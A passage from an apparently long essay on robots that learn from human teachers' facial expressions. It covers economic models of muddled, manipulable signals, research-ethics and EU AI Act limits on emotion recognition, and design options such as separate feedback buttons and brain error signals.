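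### Adding, replacing and muddling

If the learner received the spontaneous and deliberate reactions separately, disclosure could only add information, since the learner could ignore the deliberate reaction. The argument that disclosure destroys information therefore depends on the deliberate reaction replacing the spontaneous one.

Telling the teacher sometimes destroys the information. A mouth can't turn down spontaneously while it is smiling deliberately, and involuntary movements can dwindle once a person knows about them, as they did in Pfungst's two informed subjects. But a spontaneous reaction may also appear before the deliberate expression, or show in the brows while the mouth smiles. The information is then still on the teacher's face, even if the decoder misses it.

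Perhaps more often, the two reactions mix, as in a smile that is part pleasure and part show. The economists Frankel and Kartik (2019) model such mixtures in *Muddled Information*, where people differ in two ways. A person's natural action is what she would do if nobody drew conclusions from it, and her gaming ability is how easily she can push that action higher. An observer sees only the result, which could be high for either reason. Frankel and Kartik show that as the stakes rise, or as the action becomes easier to manipulate, the result reveals more about people's gaming ability and less about their natural actions. Their examples include school tests, web searches and credit scores. A high credit score can mean that someone is reliable or that she knows which accounts to open and close.

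In a follow-up, Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, write the action as

x = η + mβγ

For a teacher, x is the strength of the smile the robot sees, and η is the strength it would have had if the robot ignored faces. The remaining term is what she adds for the robot's benefit. It depends on how readily she adds to her smiles (γ), how easy smiles are to change (m), and how strongly the robot's behaviour depends on them (β). The robot estimates η by multiplying x by β and adding a constant.

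Suppose that natural smiles and gaming ability are unrelated and vary equally between teachers, and that m is 1. Then 1/(1 + β²) of the variation in smiles comes from natural reactions. The table shows this share and the robot's average squared error for four values of β. The robot would get an error of 1 if it ignored smiles and always guessed the average.

| How the robot uses smiles | β | Variation due to natural reactions | Average squared error |
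|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Makes the fewest errors | 0.59 | 74% | 0.29 |
| Keeps adjusting to what teachers do | 0.68 | 68% | 0.32 |
| Takes them at face value | 1 | 50% | 1.00 |

A robot that learned from uninformed teachers would take smiles at face value, because it has seen only natural smiles. After disclosure, it would do no better than if it ignored smiles. If its engineers kept retraining it on what teachers now do, β would settle at 0.68. Error is lowest when the robot relies on smiles less than that, at a β of 0.59. At that value, the data would seem to justify raising β to 0.74, but teachers would then exaggerate more and the data would get worse. Frankel and Kartik prove that, in their model, the best choice is always to rely on the data less than the settled value.

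Their model makes Goodhart's law more precise. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once someone relies on them for control. The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase. The link between smiles and approval is one such pattern. A robot that secretly relies on it puts no pressure on the teacher, but telling the teacher does. But in the model the link weakens gradually, and three quarters of the variation still comes from natural reactions when the robot uses smiles as well as it can.

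How much information is lost also depends on how teachers differ. If every informed teacher added the same amount to her smile, the robot could subtract it. Frankel and Kartik point out that in some settings manipulation loses no information, because the people with the most to show also find it easiest to show more. This would be true of smiles if the most pleased teachers found it easiest to smile more broadly, since the order of the smiles would stay the same. It fails if some teachers are better at exaggerating a smile however pleased they are.

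They also found that showing people's actions to additional observers can leave the existing observers worse informed. A worker training a warehouse robot might not mind if the robot reads her boredom. If her manager starts watching the recordings, she has a reason to look keen, and the robot also loses the information it could get from her face.

### Teachers who want the learner to succeed

Teachers and borrowers want different things. Every borrower wants a high credit score, however reliable she is, and every website owner wants the top place in the search results. Most teachers want the robot to know the difference between a good move and a bad one, so they are likely to smile more broadly at its successes and frown harder at its failures, which is also what the museum researchers asked for. This exaggeration makes their reactions easier to tell apart, whereas a website owner's tricks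 make every page look relevant.

Other economic theory supports the distinction. *Strategic communication of narratives* (2024) models how one party decides how much to reveal to another. The amount depends on how much their interests conflict, with thresholds separating cases where full disclosure is possible from cases where only partial disclosure is. A teacher whose aims are close to the robot's has little to hide from it. Frankel and Kartik's model better fits the nurse who scowls at a hospital robot to send it down another corridor, since she wants a particular outcome regardless of what the robot ought to learn.

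Even when teachers cooperate, the strength of their reactions can mislead a robot about how pleased they are. An eager teacher may beam at an ordinary success, while a reserved one may smile just as broadly only when she is thrilled. This wouldn't matter if the robot only needed to know whether they approve. But if it needed to know how much they approve, it could mistake eagerness for pleasure unless it learned how expressive each teacher usually is.

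Higher stakes can also make a signal more informative. Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024), in *Stakes and Signals*, tested the idea of muddled information on a national exam in Brazil. Between 2009 and 2017, federal universities in different states switched at different times to using the exam for admissions. Before the switch, students took it mainly so that the government could measure the quality of their schools. The researchers could therefore compare similar students who took the same exam when the stakes were low and when they were high.

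When the stakes rose, the gap in average scores between private and public schools widened by about 10%, as expected if wealthier students could pay for more preparation. Yet the scores became better at predicting who would stay at university and graduate, with correlations 10% to 30% higher. Preparation improved a wide range of skills, and the gains tended to be larger in the skills that best predicted success at university. Results for later earnings were inconclusive because the students had only just started work.

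Practising smiling does not make a teacher a better judge of robots in the way that preparing for an exam teaches students things that help them at university. But the trait that muddles a signal may itself be something the observer wants to know about. In a 2020 talk on their model, Frankel and Kartik noted that their result reverses if the observer is interested in gaming ability itself. It might help a robot to know how much an outcome matters to its teacher, and the effort she puts into showing her reaction is evidence of that. The museum leaderboard probably made faces easier to read in a similar way, by giving teachers more reason to care.

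### Other ways to get the same information

An informed teacher can make up the loss by signalling more clearly, but only for things she decides to signal. If her face depends on her state of mind only through what she chooses to send, a decoder cannot learn more about her state of mind from her face than that choice contains. This is the data processing inequality. For the cook, there are four equally likely combinations of right or wrong ingredient and ease or unease, which is 2 bits of information. If she smiles or frowns based only on whether the ingredient is right, the robot can get at most 1 bit from her face, and none of it concerns her unease, even with a better camera or a larger neural network.

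The same limit applies to buttons, ratings and spoken answers. Clever Hans's questioners unintentionally gave away the number they had in mind, whereas Pfungst's deliberate jerks told the horse only what Pfungst wanted. But few facial expressions are purely deliberate, so timing, small slips and movements that a teacher doesn't think to control could still give the robot extra information. Even for deliberate cues, the limit is far off, since the museum decoder got 0.24 bits out of a possible 1 from the most readable group of teachers.

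A limit on what the teacher chooses to send can shift when the robot asks her a question. If the robot asks whether its arm is coming too close, the cook may say yes, though she had thought it too trivial to mention. Asking fails if she has not noticed her unease or is embarrassed by it, and the fourth premise is strongest in those cases.

The robot can also learn from what the teacher does in the task. Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, studied this with pizzas. The robot passes ingredients to a person, who puts the pizza together. The person may have preferences about the order of the ingredients, such as cheese before sauce, and about how many can sit on the shared workspace at once. The robot assumes that she chooses her action a in situation s with probability

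P(a | s) ∝ exp(β R(s, a))

where R is how well the action suits the task and her preferences. Here β measures how reliably she picks the best action, and has nothing to do with the β in the model of smiles. If she puts the cheese on first, the robot counts this as evidence for preferences that favour it over the other things she could have done. When she presses a button to approve or reject something the robot did, it updates the same estimate.

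In simulations, the robot learned people's preferences better from actions and button feedback together than from either alone, and Candon and colleagues saw a similar trend with real users. The simulated person gave button feedback at every step. Real people rarely do, so their actions may be more useful to a robot in a real kitchen.

Actions have an advantage over facial expressions when the teacher knows that the robot is watching. She has to make the pizza anyway, and a misleading choice of ingredient could spoil it, whereas a misleading smile would not. This protection is incomplete, because players in the ultimatum game gave up money when they thought an AI was learning from their choices. Actions also reveal some things better than others. The robot can learn little from the order of her ingredients about whether its arm came too close to her face, but she might lean away or take longer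 to reach for the next ingredient.

*Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* cites earlier work on error-related potentials, electrical responses in the brain that occur when someone notices a mistake. Disclosure might change these responses less than smiles, because a teacher probably can't produce or hold them back as easily. But they would indicate only that something seemed wrong, and the robot would still have to work out whether the problem was the ingredient or the arm. The teacher would also have to wear electrodes while she cooked, which would make it hard to forget that the robot was reading her reactions.

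## Telling teachers the truth while keeping useful reactions

A robot that learns from its teacher's facial expressions can rarely hide this for long. If it changes course whenever she frowns, she will probably notice, and if it apologizes for her annoyance, she will notice sooner. Researchers can replace a participant who has found out, but a household robot has the same few teachers for years. People who discover the camera's purpose by accident may trust the robot less, and hold back more of their reactions, than people who knew from the start. Outside the laboratory, EU law now prohibits most such concealment.

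### What research ethics allows

The Belmont Report (1979), which sets out the principles behind US rules on research with people, accepts incomplete disclosure only if the research truly needs it, the researchers hide no risk that is more than minimal, and they have an adequate plan to debrief people where appropriate. The report also tells researchers to distinguish studies that disclosure would ruin from those it would merely inconvenience. If informed teachers' facial expressions were as useful as uninformed teachers', researchers would have no good reason to hide the purpose of a study. Knox and colleagues found that telling teachers the truth made no difference to their key presses, so it would be hard to justify misleading people in another study like theirs.

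The American Psychological Association's ethics code has stricter rules for deception. The study must have significant value and no effective honest alternative, and researchers may not deceive people about anything likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as they can, and no later than the end of data collection, and let people withdraw their data. Researchers sometimes need to wait until the end, because a student who learns the true purpose on Monday may tell a friend who is due to take part on Tuesday.

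Cui and colleagues withheld their study's purpose until the end of the session but did not invent a cover story, unlike Fridlund, who misled students about his electrodes.

If a teacher withdraws a video after a neural network decoder has been trained on it, deleting the video doesn't remove its effect, so researchers would have to retrain the decoder without it. They can avoid this by waiting to train until everyone has had the chance to withdraw. Withdrawals could still distort the data, because the people most embarrassed by their unguarded faces may be the most likely to withdraw.

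### What EU law requires

The EU's 2024 AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as AI "for the purpose of identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" from biometric data, such as measurements of someone's face, voice or movements. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed some of the duties that apply to these systems.

| Rule | What it says | Applies from |
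|---|---|---|
| Ban at work and in education | Nobody may use AI to infer people's emotions there, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to inform | Whoever uses the system professionally must tell the people exposed to it | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties | Systems that the Act does not ban must meet further requirements, such as human oversight | 2 December 2027 |

The ban matters most for robots that learn from workers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* count warehouses and shops as workplaces, and protect volunteers and job applicants as well as employees. A call centre may use software to detect anger in its customers' voices but not in its employees'. By the same logic, a coffee robot could learn from customers' faces but not from the staff's. A hospital robot that learned from nurses' scowls or a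 warehouse robot that learned from workers' boredom would probably be illegal.

The Commission reads the safety exception narrowly, as protecting life and health. The exception might cover a robot arm that slows down when a worker looks frightened, but not one that learns how she likes her boxes stacked. The Commission also accepts emotion recognition for an employee's own training, if the results cannot affect how the employer treats her. A company could argue that training a robot is just as harmless, but the Commission's example concerns the worker's skills, not the robot's.

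The European Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* says that people increasingly encounter emotion recognition without knowing it. In the guidelines themselves, the European Commission (2026) says that people must receive clear notice no later than their first exposure, for example through a message before a computer game starts that the game records the player's face to capture emotions. Under that rule, the debriefing that Cui and colleagues gave at the end would come too late.

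The AI Act does not require the notice to explain why the system reads emotions, though data protection law requires companies to disclose their purposes. A teacher might therefore learn that a robot reads her emotions to improve, but not that a smile makes it repeat what it just did. She would have to guess how to influence it, like the ultimatum game players who didn't know how the AI would learn.

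According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*, breaking the duty to inform can cost up to €15 million or 3% of global annual turnover, and notice alone does not make a system lawful. But the Act places no duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, amended text). So the Act does not require someone with a kitchen robot at home to tell dinner guests that it reads their faces.

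### Is approval an emotion?

Under the Commission's guidelines on the ban, concluding from a smile that a person is happy counts as emotion recognition, but noticing the smile does not. The decoder that Cui and colleagues built uses facial movements to estimate the probability that an event was good or bad, without naming an emotion. A company that used such a decoder could argue that it infers a judgement and not a feeling, since people can approve of a well-placed cup without feeling much.

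That defence would probably fail. The Act's examples of emotions include satisfaction, and the Commission wants the term read broadly. It also warns that companies can't avoid the rules by calling an emotion an attitude. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include two similar systems as examples of emotion recognition, call-centre software that judges customers' satisfaction from their voices and software that tracks players' faces and posture to find out how to improve a game. A robot that reads approval to improve its own behaviour does much the same.

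The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* identifies two remaining doubts. The Act says its concept of biometric data should follow the one in data protection law, which covers only data that can identify a person. If a court applied that definition strictly, many decoders might fall outside the rules. The ban mentions emotions but not intentions, so it might not cover a decoder that infers what a worker wants the robot to do next. The Commission thinks the ban covers both. Until a court rules otherwise, a company should assume that a decoder of approval is emotion recognition.

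A robot that treats a smile as a command has a better case for being exempt, because it only has to detect the smile. The simulated hand that Veeriah and colleagues trained comes close to working this way. A regulator could still argue that such a robot infers an intention.

### Consent first, explanation later

Researchers can ask for general consent to film people and explain the purpose afterwards, as Cui and colleagues did. This prevents any exaggeration, suppression or strategic feedback that would come from knowing the robot learns from the film, but not the changes that come from being on camera. Cui and colleagues had no informed group for comparison, so nobody knows how much the secrecy helped.

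The method works only once per person and only in research. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, so a laboratory study would be exempt but a hospital trial would not. Data protection law applies even in the laboratory.

If engineers then use the decoder on people who know its purpose, it will misread some of them. In Milli and Dragan's model, this is less harmful than using a decoder built for people who know its purpose on people who don't.

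### Teachers who forget the camera

A robot's builders could tell teachers everything at the start and wait for their attention to the camera to fade. This should reduce the exaggeration and suppression caused by self-consciousness, though there is little evidence on how long that takes. It would do less to reduce strategic feedback, because a teacher can remember the camera whenever she wants something from the robot. Teachers may also get into the habit of reacting for the machine's benefit, as the players studied by Treiman and colleagues seemed to, and continue after they stop noticing the camera.

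Waiting for a teacher to forget it is there also weakens her consent. She agreed to the camera once, but she no longer has it in mind when the robot reads her most private reactions. Regular reminders would help, but they would probably make her self-conscious again.

Alternatively, a stake in the task can take a teacher's mind off the camera, like the museum leaderboard or the pay that depended on the simulated bus. A teacher who cares about the result has less attention to spare for her expression, so real stakes should reduce both suppression and deliberate exaggeration. But they may encourage strategic feedback. If the people watching the bus had known that it could learn from their faces, their pay would have given them a reason to steer it with their expressions.

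People absorbed in a task also react to things other than the robot. In Robohub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), Candon describes a Space Invaders player who suddenly looked confused and upset, though the robot had done nothing wrong. An alien had hit her spaceship, and she had lost a life for the first time. A decoder with information about the game could ignore her expression. Cui and colleagues' decoder had no such information, which helped it work on another task. Builders may therefore have to choose between a decoder that interprets reactions well in one task and one that works on many.

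### A separate channel for teaching

A teacher has less reason to instruct the robot with her face if she has another good way to do it. The builders could give her buttons for "good" and "bad" and tell her that the camera also reads her reactions, but that she doesn't need to make expressions for it. This should reduce strategic feedback and exaggeration. It would do little to help with suppression, since a teacher who is too polite to frown may also be too polite to press "bad".

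No one seems to have tested whether this keeps teachers' facial expressions spontaneous. The closest evidence is that Thomaz and Breazeal's simulated robot learned faster once teachers had a separate way to guide it.

The main drawback is that people forget to use the buttons. Candon told Robohub that players gave little feedback because they were busy with the game. In her study of reminders, asking for feedback "so we can be a better team" did not produce more of it than asking "so I can be a better teammate", though players felt their feedback was more helpful. Speech may also be a poor separate channel because, as Candon notes, a sarcastic "good job" doesn't mean the robot did well.

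Candon suggests that a visible reaction might be a good moment for the robot to ask for explicit feedback. Stiber, Taylor and Huang's robot already does something somewhat similar, asking a question when its partner's reaction suggests an error. A teacher has little to gain by faking a frown if the robot only responds with a question, but if it visibly changed its behaviour after every frown, she would have a reason to use her expressions to control it.

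### Discounting deliberate reactions

A decoder could also estimate whether each reaction was deliberate and give deliberate ones less weight. This could reduce the influence of exaggerated reactions and strategic feedback, but it can't recover suppressed reactions, which leave little on the teacher's face to decode.

The invented cook performs her reactions in three handovers out of ten. The robot reads her unease correctly 60% of the time when she isn't performing, and no better than chance when she is. Suppose a detector can tell performed reactions from spontaneous ones 80% of the time, about as well as software does with smiles. In 100 handovers, it would flag 24 of the 30 performed reactions and wrongly flag 14 of the 70 spontaneous ones. The robot's readings would be right 59% of the time for unflagged reactions and 54% for flagged ones. Under Bayes' rule, a flagged reaction should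 count about 40% as much as an unflagged one.

| What the robot can detect | Bits about her unease per 100 handovers |
|---|---|
| Nothing to detect, because she never performs | 2.9 |
| Every performance | 2.0 |
| Performances, with 80% accuracy | 1.6 |
| No performances | 1.4 |

The imperfect detector recovers only about a third of what a perfect one would. These figures also assume that its mistakes are unrelated to how the teacher feels. If it tended to mistake her strongest spontaneous reactions, which can look posed, for deliberate ones, it might recover even less.

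A more serious objection is that the deliberate reaction is sometimes the one that matters. A teacher who frowns on purpose because the robot is about to knock over a glass wants it to stop. If the robot discounted her frown as insincere, it would be ignoring an instruction. The detector should therefore give deliberate reactions less weight only as evidence of unguarded feeling, and a separate part of the system should treat them as instructions.

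### Brain responses to errors

Some researchers have turned to error-related potentials, the brain's electrical responses to noticing a mistake. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* describes them as automatic and involuntary. In principle, using them as feedback could reduce exaggeration, suppression and strategic feedback.

*Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, a master's thesis by Suzie Kim, gives the most detailed recent results. Kim used existing recordings of 12 people who had watched a real robot do things they didn't expect. A small neural network took two seconds of brain activity and estimated the probability p that the person had noticed an error. The robot then received a reward of

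r = 1 − p

which Kim combined with a reward for finishing the task and a penalty for hitting things. The task was a simulated one, in which an arm had to pick up a can and put it down elsewhere without touching the obstacles around it.

The network was right 70% to 90% of the time for most people, but barely better than chance for some. If errors and correct actions were equally common, 70% accuracy would give 0.12 bits per response and 90% would give 0.53, compared with 0.24 for the most readable faces in the museum. Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts when it learned from brain signals, 54% when it learned from a detailed hand-written reward, and none when it learned only from success and collisions. Kim calls the first two results comparable, but they differ by 15 percentage points and results varied widely between runs.

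*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) reports faster learning on a simpler task, in which a robot arm with seven joints reached for a target among obstacles. Whether it succeeded more often than an arm that learned without brain signals depended on how much weight the researchers gave the signals.

The brain signals used with Kim's simulated arm were recorded from people watching a different robot, so the experiment can't show whether the signals change when people know that a robot is learning from them. Involuntary signals can depend on what someone knows, as the head movements of Pfungst's informed subjects did. Teachers can also stop paying attention, and Kim suggests that differences in engagement may explain some of the variation between people.

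Brain signals are hard to use in practice because a teacher must wear electrodes, and many earlier systems needed calibration for each user. The Commission lists brain recordings as a source of biometric data, but whether noticing a mistake counts as an emotion is even less clear than whether approval does. Consent also matters more for brain signals than for faces, because a teacher can't keep a reaction private if she can't control the signal that reveals it.

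### The case for teacher control

There is a good argument for giving the teacher more control over her reactions, which all these options treat as a problem to work around. A teacher who knows which signals the robot uses can decide what to share with it and can correct it when it misinterprets them. The Space Invaders player who lost a life could have told the robot that her expression wasn't about its behaviour, but only if she had known it was reading her face.

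Teachers also do not always want the robot to learn from their unguarded reactions. A deliberate frown at a dropped cup may be better feedback than a spontaneous laugh because the teacher has considered what the robot should do next. Deliberate signals can work well, as they did for the user in Veeriah and colleagues' study. Candon began her doctorate intending to have robots learn only from implicit feedback, found this too hard, and now combines it with button presses.

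The argument for giving teachers control is strongest when a robot serves one person, who will live with whatever it learns. If the cook would rather not mention that the arm makes her uneasy, the robot can still work as she asks. The argument is weaker when other people share the robot, because the nurse who scowls to send it down another corridor is using that same control. It also depends on teachers using their control, and many stop pressing buttons or say "affirmative" when they may not mean it.

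A robot could show the teacher how it had read each reaction and let her use a button to correct mistakes, such as the one about the lost life. She would then understand what she had agreed to. She would also learn which expressions the robot responds to, so her expressions would probably become more deliberate over time.
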